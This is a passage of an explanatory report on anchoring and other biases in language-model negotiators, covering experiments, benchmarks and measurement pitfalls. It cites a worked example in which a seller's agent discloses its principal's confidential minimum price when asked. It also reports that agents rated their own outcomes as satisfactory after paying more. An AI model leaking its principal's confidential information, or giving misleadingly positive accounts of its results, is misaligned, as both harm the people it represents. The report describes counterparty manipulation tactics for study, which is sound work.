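# Anchoring, framing and other cognitive biases in language-model negotiators

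## Bargaining terms and the human biases at issue

A language-model negotiator is a computer program that bargains over prices or contract terms in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The program bargains on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal, with a human or machine on the other side, called the counterparty. Since the 1970s, psychologists have documented systematic errors in how people judge quantities, and later work found similar errors in how they strike deals. Researchers now run versions of these psychology experiments on language models.

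Companies already use automated negotiators. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, list the retailer Walmart, whose chatbots negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, the fashion retailer ASOS, whose bot Nibble haggles with shoppers, and Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace with a language-model agent for talks between buyers and sellers. Other products work for consumers. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, describe Pine AI, which negotiates bills and cancels subscriptions by telephone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses to ask about prices. (Li works at Pine AI.)

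### A sale with $600 to divide

Suppose a dealer has offered a seller $400 for a second-hand bicycle, so the seller will take no less than that from anyone else. The buyer can get an equivalent bicycle in a shop for $1,000 and will pay no more than that. These figures are the parties' reservation values, the worst price each would still accept. Each party knows only its own reservation value.

The zone of possible agreement runs from $400 to $1,000. Its $600 width is the surplus, which the final price divides between the two parties. At $850, the seller gains $450 over the dealer's offer and the buyer saves $150 against the shop's price. The dealer's offer and the shop's bicycle are the outside options, which the parties fall back on if the talks fail. Here they fix the reservation values. If the dealer raised the offer to $500, the seller's minimum would rise with it, the surplus would shrink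 to $500, and a higher final price would need no psychological explanation.

Experiments cover goods from cheap household items to factories, so dollar amounts do not compare well across them. A normalised price solves this by putting every deal on one scale:

normalised price = (price − seller's minimum) / (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

The result is 0 when the price is the seller's minimum and 1 when it is the buyer's maximum. It equals the seller's share of the surplus, as defined in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), and the buyer gets the rest.

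| Price of the bicycle | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Normalised price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $0 | $600 | 0 |
| $550 | $150 | $450 | 0.25 |
| $700 | $300 | $300 | 0.5 |
| $850 | $450 | $150 | 0.75 |
| $1,100 | $700 | −$100 | 1.17 |

A value above 1, as in the last row, means that the buyer paid more than their maximum, and a value below 0 means that the seller accepted less than their minimum. In either case, that party would have done better to walk away. Sometimes no zone exists. If the shop sold the bicycle for $350, for example, no price would suit both parties and the right outcome would be no deal. Bergemann and colleagues deliberately include such cases, which make up about 35% of their test scenarios. Any agreement in these cases is a mistake by at least one side.

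The usual benchmark is the equal split, $700 here, which John Nash's 1950 bargaining theory predicts when the two parties are in symmetric positions. But a departure from it is weak evidence of bias, because the order of offers and the parties' patience can also move the price. In the game that Fu and colleagues use, for example, two players divide 100 points in at most three stages. The first player proposes in stages one and three, the second proposes in stage two, and both get nothing if they have not agreed by the end. Each stage of delay multiplies the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

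If both players care only about points, we can find the split by reasoning backwards. In stage three the first player can demand all 100 points, which after two delays are worth 0.36 × 100 = 36. So in stage two the second player must offer the first 60, since 0.6 × 60 = 36, and keeps 40, worth 16 after one delay. In stage one the first player therefore needs to offer only 16 and keeps 84. A lopsided price can thus result from sound reasoning by both players. Real people do not bargain this ruthlessly, though. The economists Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth found in 1989 that behaviour did not closely match such predictions, apparently because fairness matters to people.

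### How researchers set up a model to bargain

Bergemann and colleagues give each model a system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the conversation. The prompt assigns the role of buyer or seller, states the reservation value, describes the item, and gives the goal as a formula. For the buyer, the formula is its maximum price minus the price paid, or zero without a deal. The seller posts a listing price, the buyer responds, and the two alternate for up to ten rounds.

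Within a turn, the model can send a message in plain English, but it makes binding moves through tool calls, which are fixed-format commands that the surrounding software executes. It can use these commands to offer a price, accept or reject the counterparty's offer, look up past market prices, or end the talks and take its outside option. Because offers have their own command, researchers do not have to guess whether "I was thinking of something around $800" is an offer, a hint or a remark about the market. If they had to guess, they could not reliably say who gained what. Before it acts, the model also writes out reasoning that the counterparty does not see.

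This prompt gives negotiating advice, such as to open aggressively and to make smaller concessions as the negotiation goes on. A model that opens high under such a prompt is at least partly following instructions, so comparisons between experiments depend on what each prompt recommended.

In self-play, the same model plays both sides, with a separate prompt and separate private values for each role. Bergemann and colleagues include self-play in a larger tournament, where each of five models negotiates with every model, including itself, as buyer and as seller. Each pairing covers the same 600 listings, for 15,000 negotiations in total. Self-play is convenient and prevents one side from being the more capable model. But if a model asks for too much as a seller and gives way too easily as a buyer, both habits affect the final price, and their effects are hard to separate. To measure the buyer's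 response alone, an experimenter has to fix the seller's offers in advance.

Some of the models in these experiments are reasoning models, which their developers have trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Bergemann and colleagues labelled OpenAI's o3 as one in their tournament. The term refers to the training, so prompting a model for a few lines of private reasoning, as they did, does not make it a reasoning model.

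### Anchors, frames and deadlines in human bargaining

An anchor is a number seen early that pulls later judgements or offers towards it. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

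The experiment is clean because participants could see that the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, so they had no sensible reason to infer anything from its number. Tversky and Kahneman explained the effect as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the number they are given and stop adjusting too soon. According to a later account, selective accessibility, an anchor brings to mind facts that are consistent with it. A buyer who hears $1,500 for the bicycle starts to think about its light frame and forgets the worn tyres.

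A first offer, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, can carry information, because the person who makes it knows their own limit. Suppose the buyer thinks that the seller's minimum is either $400 or $800, with equal probability, and that sellers with the higher minimum are twice as likely to open at $1,500. After hearing $1,500, the buyer should put the chance of the higher minimum at two in three, which raises the expected minimum from $600 to about $667. A somewhat higher counteroffer is then reasonable, and only movement beyond what the information justifies is bias. Oesch and Galinsky, in *First offers in negotiations*, a review of the human research, treat the first offer both as information about the other side's limit and as an anchor.

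There is some evidence that people move too far toward a first offer. In three experiments, *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) found that the party who made the first offer got the better outcome, and that first offers strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the recipient thought about the opponent's alternatives, the opponent's reservation value, or the recipient's own target. This fits better with recipients neglecting considerations they already had than with their weighing the offer correctly, since redirecting their attention should not then have removed its effect. According to Oesch and Galinsky, first offers explained more than half of the variance in outcomes in simulated price negotiations between experienced managers. That figure is harder to interpret as bias, because a seller with a high minimum may both open high and settle high.

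The later literature supports the advice to open ambitiously more strongly than the advice to open first. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Negotiators who went first did better than those who went second by 0.42 standard deviations, and those who opened ambitiously did better than those who opened moderately by 1.14. Two statistical corrections for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced the advantage of going first to −0.03 and 0.10, neither distinguishable from zero. One of those corrections also halved the estimate for ambitious offers, to 0.56, with an interval that just included zero. The most robust finding was the correlation between the size of the first offer and the final price.

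Ambitious openings also produced more impasses, an effect of 0.42 standard deviations, and left the recipients less satisfied. An average price over completed deals leaves out impasses, so a fair test of any negotiator, human or machine, must also report how often talks collapsed. Of the 374 effects, 366 came from laboratory studies, written scenarios or classroom exercises.

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses. If the seller listed the bicycle at $1,000, an offer of $700 can be accurately described to the seller as "$300 above your minimum" or "$300 below your asking price". In the studies that Oesch and Galinsky review, negotiators who thought in terms of gains demanded less, conceded more and settled more often.

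Roth, J. Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker reported in 1988 that agreements in bargaining experiments cluster just before the deadline. In *Bargaining under a deadline*, Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) say that this pattern varies far less with bargaining conditions than other features of the outcome do. It also occurs outside the laboratory. In one sample of civil lawsuits they cite, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial.

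Negotiators who settle late or accept worse terms under a deadline may be acting strategically rather than giving way under pressure. Whoever makes the last feasible offer can present it as take it or leave it, so a negotiator can gain by waiting. Gneezy and colleagues tested this with a game in which a proposer could keep raising an offer out of 25 tokens until the responder accepted or the proposer gave up. If players care only about their own tokens, the responder should in theory get 24 without a deadline and 1 with one. The average accepted offer was 13.3 tokens without a deadline, 11.5 with a three-minute deadline and 10.5 with a one-minute deadline. The deadlines moved the split in the predicted direction, but by much less than predicted. A late agreement, or a worse price under a real deadline, therefore does not establish a bias. A better test uses a deadline that has no consequences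 if missed, or one that the counterparty has made up.

### What counts as an exploit

In this report, an exploit is a counterparty's move that shifts the deal without changing the payoffs or supplying true, relevant information. In the bicycle example, if the seller adds a new lock to the sale, the payoffs change. If the seller mentions a real $950 offer from someone else, the buyer learns something true about the seller's outside option. Neither move is an exploit, even if it raises the price. Inventing the other offer would be an exploit, and so would falsely claiming that the seller's own offer expires tonight.

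Li and Shi describe counterparties who probe, pressure, flatter or create false urgency to get information or concessions that the principal did not authorise. In their worked example, a used-car buyer asks for the lowest price the seller would accept, and the seller's agent reveals the confidential minimum of $12,000. The answer gives away most of the seller's bargaining position, although the question changes no payoff and provides no information about the car.

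An agent can be exploited without being biased. A careful human might also believe a plausible lie about a rival buyer, and that would be reasonable if such claims are usually true. Extreme opening offers are hard to interpret for the same reason, since in ordinary markets they often carry some information. An experimenter can remove that information by choosing the opening at random, but an agent that doesn't know this may respond as it would to a real seller. The case for bias is much stronger if the opening still moves the price when the agent has been told that the number is random or already knows the other side's reservation value.

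## Extreme first offers from the other side

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) gave an early sign that opening offers affect the prices language models agree on. It reports 100 games on NegotiationArena, a software platform where two models play simple bargaining games. OpenAI's GPT-4 played both the buyer and the seller of a single object. In each game, the seller's production cost was drawn at random from 20 to 40 units of an invented currency, and the buyer's maximum from 60 to 80. Each side saw only its own figure, and the seller always made the first offer. The opening and final prices had a rank correlation of 0.716, where 1 means a higher opening price always goes with a higher final price and 0 means the two orderings are unrelated.

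Some of this may come from a habit of splitting the difference. Bianchi and colleagues also found that both sides tended to make each new proposal close to the average of the latest two. Suppose the seller opens at 60, the buyer answers 30, and both then follow this rule exactly. The next proposals are 45, 37.5 and 41.25, and they approach 40, which is one third of the opening plus two thirds of the buyer's reply. If the seller opens at 75 and the buyer still answers 30, the proposals approach 45. A seller who knows about the habit can exploit it, because the final price rises by a third of any increase in the opening, even if the buyer's view of the object's value never changes.

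In the same work, when the researchers raised the buyer's maximum to about ten times the seller's cost, GPT-4 answered the seller's opening offer with a *higher* price in 41% of trials, compared with 11% with ordinary values. Prompting it to be self-interested made no significant difference. Offering more is clearly a mistake, whatever the buyer believes about the seller, because the buyer can always accept the seller's price instead. Anchoring is harder to classify as a mistake, because moving some way towards a seller's price can be sensible.

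### A seller with instructions to anchor

NegotiationArena recorded whatever openings the seller happened to choose. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, changed the seller's behaviour on purpose. They took 161 items from CraigslistBargain, a dataset of haggling over online listings that gives a target price for each side. They ran every item twice, with newly drawn personality descriptions for both agents, which made 322 simulated negotiations in each of three conditions:

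- In the baseline, neither side received any instruction about anchoring.
- In the anchoring condition, the researchers explained the effect to the seller and told it to open above its target price, without saying how far above.
- In the warned condition, the seller had the same instruction, and the researchers told the buyer about it and added advice on how to respond.

The buyer's prompt gave a preferred price but no firm limit, and said the buyer could accept a higher price if the item was really good or came with other perks. Takenami and colleagues included this allowance to keep talks from collapsing.

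They scored each deal by how close the price came to each side's target:

buyer's utility = (buyer's maximum − price) / (buyer's maximum − buyer's target)

seller's utility = (price − seller's minimum) / (seller's target − seller's minimum)

A utility of 1 means that a party got its target price, and 0 means that the price equalled its reservation value. The agents had no reservation values, so the researchers added them for scoring by dividing the gap between the two targets in the ratio 3:4:3. For one apartment, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550, which makes the seller's minimum $1,836 and the buyer's maximum $2,244. A negative utility for the buyer therefore means that it paid more than a limit the researchers had assumed and the agent never saw, so it isn't evidence that the agent broke its instructions.

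Takenami and colleagues measure anchoring by what they call susceptibility, the drop in the buyer's utility from the baseline to the anchoring condition. The first four models in the table bargained against copies of themselves. The reasoning models faced different models as sellers, o1 against GPT-4o and QwQ against Qwen2.5.

| Buyer | Baseline utility | Seller anchors | Seller anchors, buyer warned | Susceptibility |
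|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 | 0.41 |
| o1 | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| QwQ | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Rounding accounts for the small mismatches. GPT-4o's loss of 0.38 means the price rose by about a quarter of the distance between the two targets. The GPT-4o seller's average utility rose from 0.61 to 0.98, so the average deal was almost exactly at the seller's target. For each of the four models that played both sides, all differences among the three conditions were statistically significant.

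Individual deals varied widely around these averages, partly because small price differences change the utility a lot when goods are cheap. For a stool with targets of $13 and $15, a one-dollar difference in price changes the utility by 0.71.

The apartment gives a closer view of one pair of negotiations, with GPT-4o on both sides.

| Seller's instruction | Seller's prices | Buyer's offers | Final price | Buyer's utility |
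|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about anchoring | $2,550, $2,300, $2,150 | $1,530, $1,900 | $2,150 | 0.13 |
| Open above target | $2,750, $2,650, $2,450 | $1,530, $1,900 | $2,450 | −0.29 |

The buyer paid $300 more when the seller anchored, a utility loss of 0.42, which is close to the model's average. In both negotiations, it opened at its target and then offered $1,900 (in the second, as the middle of a range from $1,800 to $2,000). In this example at least, the high opening raised the price the buyer agreed to but didn't affect the prices it proposed.

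Paying higher prices barely changed the buyers' reported satisfaction. After each negotiation, the agents answered a 16-question survey, designed for people, about the outcome, themselves, the process and the relationship. GPT-4o buyers' average rating of the outcome rose from 4.96 in the baseline to 5.00 in the anchoring condition, and their rating of the process rose from 5.30 to 5.42. Satisfaction with the outcome fell by 0.04 for GPT-4 buyers and 0.03 for Qwen2.5 buyers. The researchers also read 50 pairs of GPT-4o dialogues, and in 32 of them the buyer was more satisfied in the anchoring condition.

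Takenami and colleagues suggest that the buyer counts it as a success when the seller comes down from a high price. Whether or not a model feels anything like success, its self-ratings are a poor guide for its principal. A firm that asked its agent how the talks had gone would not learn that anything was wrong. The absolute scores are less dependable than the comparison between conditions, since they shifted when the researchers gave a model the finished transcript and asked again. For instance, GPT-4o buyers' average self-rating in the baseline rose from 5.16 to 5.97.

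Warning the buyer recovered about a sixth of the loss for GPT-4o, a quarter for GPT-4, nearly a third for Llama 3 and about half for Qwen2.5. The warning also included advice to stay focused on the target, counter with a price close to the buyer's ideal and ask the seller to justify a high price. This advice might help a buyer against any seller. The study did not test it against a seller that did not anchor, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from resisting the anchor and how much from better haggling in general.

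The results for reasoning models are more mixed than the paper's summary, which calls them less prone to anchoring. Without a warning, o1 lost 0.40 and GPT-4o lost 0.38 against the same seller. The o1 buyer got a better price than GPT-4o in the anchoring condition, but by about the same margin as in the baseline, so its advantage there came from better bargaining in general. It resisted the anchor better only with the warning, when it lost 0.20 and GPT-4o lost 0.32. In the apartment negotiation, after a warning and an opening offer of $2,850, a GPT-4o buyer settled at $2,400 and an o1 buyer settled at $1,950.

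QwQ lost less either way. Its developers built it on Qwen2.5, so the comparison between those two comes closer to isolating the extra training in long reasoning. Qwen2.5 lost 0.41 without a warning and 0.20 with one, while QwQ lost 0.26 and nothing at all. One reasoning model out of two is thin support for the idea that longer deliberation protects a buyer who does not know what the seller is doing. (The personality descriptions made no detectable difference. None of the five traits that the researchers varied correlated significantly with susceptibility in any model.)

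### Do the correlations in newer models show anchoring?

All the models in that experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) used the NegotiationArena game to test two frontier models from late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model played 100 games against itself, with the same ranges for the private values. The rank correlation between normalised opening and final prices was about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini.

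Ríos and colleagues then repeated the games at other temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of each word, and the main runs used 0.7. At a temperature of 0, the correlations were 0.71 for Claude and 0.90 for Gemini, and at 1 they were 0.90 and 0.92. They conclude that anchoring persists in frontier models despite their stronger reasoning. The temperature runs make it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of one sampling setting, but they do not address a problem in the measure itself.

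Both normalised prices contain the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum. When those values change from game to game, they push both numbers the same way, whatever the agents do. Take a seller who opens at 55 in every game and a buyer who always ends up paying 50:

| Seller's minimum | Buyer's maximum | Normalised opening | Normalised final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
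| 40 | 80 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The correlation is perfect, although the opening and the final price were the same in every game, so one cannot have influenced the other. These three games are a convenient example because both private values rise together. But the correlation is still above 0.9 if we draw the two values independently from the ranges that Ríos and colleagues used, and keep the opening at 55 and the price at 50. The example is also fairly close to how the models behaved, since their openings clustered at a few round numbers, especially 50.

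A correlation of 0.91 between the opening offer and the final price could reflect strong anchoring, none, or anything in between. Final prices were also close to the opening offers, but this does not necessarily mean that buyers gave in at once. The private values averaged 30 and 70, so an equal split is 50, and a buyer who accepts an opening of 50 does no worse on average than the textbook benchmark.

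The 0.716 figure from NegotiationArena is based on raw prices, so it avoids the built-in link, but sellers with higher costs still have reason to open high and settle high. Comparing games with the same private values would remove the influence of these costs.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of model agents bargaining over supply contracts, looks at different types of buyer separately, which can reveal differences that a single figure for all negotiations would hide. When the buyer opened, final payment terms stayed close to the opening proposal for every type of buyer, but final quantities were only moderately linked to it. When the seller opened, the overall correlation between opening and final terms was 0.164 for quantity and 0.381 for payment, and the strength of the link varied by type of buyer.

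*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for anchoring. Its agents, which ran on the reasoning model Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. The researchers randomly drew the weight each agent placed on each term. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price depended strongly on the first price anyone proposed and only weakly on the weight either side placed on price. The normalisation problem does not arise because these prices are in dollars. The first price also cannot simply be a proxy for the agents' weights on price, because those weights only weakly predicted the final price.

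The agents may still have had a sensible reason to leave the price near where it started. They had nine other terms to negotiate, and price accounted for only 17% of the buyer's utility on average, while the vehicle model, interior, warranty and service package together accounted for more than half. But Cosentino and colleagues found that the agents did not trade sensibly on other terms. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got essentially the same price as sellers who did not. This supports their view that agents adjust locally from the numbers in front of them, without working out what each term is worth. However, the models chose their own openings, so the association could also come from whatever led an agent to open high.

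### Firm sellers also concede less

A negotiator who opens high often intends to hold out. The final price will then be high even if the counterparty ignores the opening offer and responds only to the later refusals to lower the price.

The researchers in Kyoto avoided part of this problem by deciding which sellers would anchor, so their results show that the *instruction* raised prices. But beyond a number, the instruction also named the anchoring effect, described it as a cognitive bias and told the seller to use it to gain an advantage. A model that reads this may bargain harder throughout.

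The apartment dialogues fit that suspicion. The anchoring seller's final price was $300 higher than the baseline seller's. Its opening price was $200 higher, and it then came down by $300 instead of $400. Its first concession was $100, compared with $250 in the baseline. The anchoring seller also mentioned a possible utility package and more flexible lease terms, and the buyer referred to these when it agreed to $2,450. The buyer's prompt allowed it to pay more for perks, so part of the extra $300 may have been payment for a better offer, although the seller had promised nothing definite.

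One pair of dialogues isn't enough to determine how much of the average loss comes from the opening and how much from the later firmness. Two papers from November 2026 suggest that neither is a reliable proxy for the other. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), buyers' opening offers in English and Korean differed by only 0.024 on a normalised scale, but agreed prices averaged 0.513 in English and 0.263 in Korean. Sellers conceded much more in Korean, and buyers slightly less. The comparison covers only the 279 negotiations that ended in agreement, and the language also affected which ones did, so it isn't evidence that Korean gets buyers a better price in general. It does show that agreed prices can differ widely even when buyers open at nearly the same level.

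The other paper, *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), compared a new method of structuring a model's thinking with ordinary thinking. Buyers using the new method opened lower by 3.74% of the listing price. Their offers then rose by 1.78 points more during the talks, which erased nearly half of the difference and left their final prices 1.95 points lower. Because the method changed how buyers thought at every step, their later moves could have raised or lowered the final price independently of the first offer, so these figures don't show how much of a change in the first offer reaches the final price.

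### When a high opening is evidence

A higher opening offer could still be a good reason for the buyer to offer more even if the seller's later behaviour were identical, as in the bicycle example. Extending that calculation to the buyer's offer gives an upper limit on the increase.

Suppose a buyer values an item at $1,000 and knows that the seller's cost is equally likely to be $400 or $700. The expected cost is $550, so the buyer aims for $775, the midpoint between that and its own value. Suppose also that 80% of high-cost sellers and 40% of low-cost sellers open at $1,000.

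The seller now opens at $1,000. Out of 100 sellers, 50 have the high cost and 40 of those open at this price, while 20 of the 50 low-cost sellers do the same. The chance that this seller has the high cost is therefore 40 out of 60, or two thirds. The expected cost becomes

(2/3 × $700) + (1/3 × $400) = $600

and the midpoint moves to $800. The opening justifies an increase of $25 and no further. If the buyer goes to $850, the remaining $50 calls for another explanation, and anchoring is a candidate.

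The opening offer affects this calculation only through how much more often high-cost sellers make it than low-cost ones, not directly through its size. If both kinds were equally likely to ask for $5,000, the buyer should stay at $775 after hearing it. Under this rule, no belief about the seller's cost could support a target above $850, which is what a buyer certain of the high cost would aim for.

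This benchmark is Bayesian because it combines the buyer's prior beliefs with the likelihood of the new evidence under each possibility. The midpoint rule is a simplification, since a buyer trying to maximise its expected gain would also weigh the risk of losing the deal. But any fixed rule is enough to separate the two effects, provided we know how the buyer would act on each belief.

The calculation also assumes that the buyer knows what the item is worth to it. This is true in the NegotiationArena games, where the prompt gives the buyer's value, but not in the Kyoto experiment, where the buyer had a price it hoped to pay and permission to go higher for a really good item. A buyer that paid more in that experiment might have reasonably inferred from a high asking price that the item was better.

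In the warned condition, the researchers told the buyer that the seller would start above its actual target, so the opening offer revealed much less about quality or cost and the buyer had less reason to be influenced by it. GPT-4o still lost 0.32 in utility relative to the baseline, which was most of what it had lost without the warning. This is the strongest sign of bias in the experiment, but it is not proof, because the warned buyers also faced sellers instructed to gain an advantage, and those sellers may have conceded less.

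### Openings assigned at random

To separate bias from inference and from firmness, an experimenter needs to control the seller, for example by using a program that draws its opening offer at random, independently of the seller's cost, and then follows a fixed script. A buyer that knows the opening offer is random should not adjust its own offers in response, while a buyer that doesn't know may adjust them as far as the Bayesian benchmark allows.

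A scripted seller cannot keep both its later prices and its concessions the same across different opening offers. Suppose the program opens at either $1,000 or $1,500 and asks for $850 in the second round in both cases. It has then conceded $150 in one case and $650 in the other, and the buyer may respond to the apparent generosity. If the program instead comes down by $150 in both cases, its second prices are $850 and $1,350, so the high opener is still asking for more. Measuring the buyer's first counteroffer avoids this problem, because the seller has not yet conceded anything. Final prices and the number of failed talks are still worth recording, since the principal cares about them and ambitious openings led to more impasses among people. A buyer that walks away from an extreme seller may lose a good deal even though it has not been anchored.

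*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) fixed the seller's initial price for a camera at either $550 or $520 in tests of OpenAI and Google models. The higher opening generally led to higher deal prices, and prices were lower still when the buyer opened. Because the experimenters chose the opening price, a tougher seller cannot explain why it was high. But the buyer could still take the price as information, and the seller that started at $550 had to concede more to reach any given price.

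The closest approach to the full design is TERMS-Bench, a benchmark from May 2026. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, against a simulated counterparty whose every decision follows a known formula. A language model puts the counterparty's moves into words and has no influence on its prices. When the counterparty is a seller, its opening price is

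reservation value + (harshness × adjustment for urgency and stance × room above the reservation value) + noise

The program draws the harshness at random, keeps it hidden from the agent and does not use it again. Each model faced the same 1,800 negotiations with the same draws, and the counterparty opened half of them. Because all the formulas are known, Zhang and colleagues can compute exactly what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe about the counterparty after each move.

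In this simulation, an extreme opening affects later prices because each new price closes only part of the gap between the previous price and the reservation value. If a seller with a reservation value of $400 closes 30% of the gap each time, an opening of $1,000 leads to $820 and then $694, while an opening of $1,500 leads to $1,170 and then $939. But the seller's willingness to accept an offer depends on how far the offer exceeds the reservation value, the seller's urgency, the time left and how the buyer has been conceding, not on the seller's own opening. A buyer's offer of $600 therefore has the same chance of being accepted after either opening, all else being equal.

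In one version of the test, the researchers also tell the agent the counterparty's true reservation value, urgency and stance, so the opening offer can reveal nothing further about them. Sorting those negotiations by how harsh the opening offer was and comparing the agents' first counteroffers would be close to an ideal test for anchoring. But the headline results average over all openings, so they do not show the size of the effect.

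Counting failed talks as zero, every model averaged between 52% and 69% of the surplus except GPT-4o-mini, a small and much older model that averaged 19%. Claude Opus 4.7 got 66% and GPT-5.5 got 61%. A simple program that conceded 30% of its remaining room with each offer got 39%. This is indirect evidence that a scripted opponent's first number does not pull the newer models to the unfavorable end of the zone of possible agreement, though they may still pay more after a harsh opening than after a mild one.

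The benchmark also gives a reason to apply the Bayesian test cautiously. The models' stated beliefs about the counterparty did not become more accurate over ten rounds, and for some models they got worse. Yet supplying the exact Bayesian beliefs closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best possible strategy, and 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model can hold the right belief about a seller's cost and still make a poor offer, so paying more than the benchmark recommends does not by itself show that the opening was the cause. Showing that requires comparing the same model's offers after high and low openings.

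In a variant with real products, the agents also saw price statistics from Amazon's catalogue. All eleven models tested then lost less surplus to the language of the counterparty's messages than before, and the stronger models tended to do better overall. Zhang and colleagues describe the product's reference price as an anchor, and relying on an anchor was right in this case.

No published experiment on models released in the second half of 2026 appears to have randomly assigned the opening price and reported the deals that followed each one. The two November papers let the agents choose the opening price, and the models in TERMS-Bench date from May or earlier.

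## Opening prices the models choose themselves

An opening price can anchor even the agent that chose it. A language model reads the whole conversation before writing each reply, so it rereads its own first offer in every later round. Staying near that offer is not always a bias, because a negotiator who keeps withdrawing offers loses credibility, and the original price may still be reasonable in later rounds.

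Evidence from outside bargaining suggests that models favour their own earlier answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), models answered questions, stated their confidence, received advice and then answered again. When a model could see its first answer, its confidence in that answer rose without any relevant new information, and it became less likely to change it when the advice disagreed. In bargaining, however, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* reports that smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini sometimes backtrack on price, as when a buyer makes an offer and then lowers it.

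### Round numbers whatever the cost

Ríos and colleagues examined how sellers' opening prices related to their private costs in NegotiationArena games. Costs ranged from 20 to 40, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro opened mostly at a few multiples of five, above all 50, and often asked the same price at quite different costs. Prices calculated from cost would have varied widely. Ríos and colleagues call this pattern semantic anchoring. They do not trace the 50 to any number the seller had seen, so it may just reflect a preference for familiar numbers.

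They also warn that the habit could make a seller predictable and so exploitable. But it hides the seller's cost rather well. If every seller opens at 50, a buyer learns nothing about the cost from that price and should still expect it to be 30, the middle of the range. If sellers with costs below 30 open at 50 and the others at 60, a buyer who hears 50 can lower that estimate to 25. A seller that always asked for one and a half times its cost would reveal far more, because a buyer who knew the rule could work out the cost exactly.

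Buyers in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* revealed more about themselves. Those with high demand opened with different quantities from those with low demand, so the seller could infer which kind it was probably facing.

A buyer can learn a seller's habit of opening at round numbers. A buyer who expects an opening of 50 knows that it will probably never have to pay more than that, which limits what the seller can earn. If the buyer's maximum is 70, a seller who opens at 50 can get at most 60% of the surplus when its cost is 20, and at most a third when its cost is 40.

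Even so, asking the same price at every cost can be reasonable. If a seller knows that buyers' maximums are spread evenly between 60 and 80 and can make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer, the best price for any cost from 20 to 40 is 60, which every buyer will accept. With a cost of 40, for example, a price of 70 would earn 30 from half of the buyers, or 15 on average, while a price of 60 would earn 20 from every buyer. By this standard, opening at 50 is a mistake because it's too low, not because it ignores the cost. The sellers in the experiment didn't know the buyers' range, though, so they could not have done this calculation.

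Among people, a round asking price can carry information. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online negotiations and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. According to *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, earlier work had attributed the low offers to bias and advised sellers to avoid round numbers. Backus and colleagues instead treat the round number as cheap talk, a costless signal that the seller will take less for a better chance of selling. A buyer who reads a model's asking price of 50 this way may be wrong, since the model asks for 50 whether it has 30 units of room to concede or 10.

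### A house sale with the target in the prompt

In *LLM Rationalis*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in the sale of a house. The asking price was $240,000, the seller's minimum $225,000 and the buyer's maximum $235,000, so an equal split would be $230,000. Four small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini) each played 100 games against themselves. All four had a median buyer "anchor" of $225,000, the seller's minimum. For human buyers, the median was $230,500 in conversation and $229,800 when the two sides exchanged only numbers.

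The human figures come from *Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023), which recruited 521 people through university behavioural labs, about two thirds of them students. Participants completed 230 negotiations in typed numbers and 178 by voice, and earned a bonus of $1 for every $1,000 by which the price was better than their limit. The bonus makes this a better human benchmark than unpaid role play, but the participants were not experienced house buyers.

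It would be natural to conclude that people opened near the midpoint while models opened at the seller's floor. Shah and colleagues do describe the anchor as the initial offer in one place, but the number they report comes from a curve fitted to all of an agent's offers:

offer in turn x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

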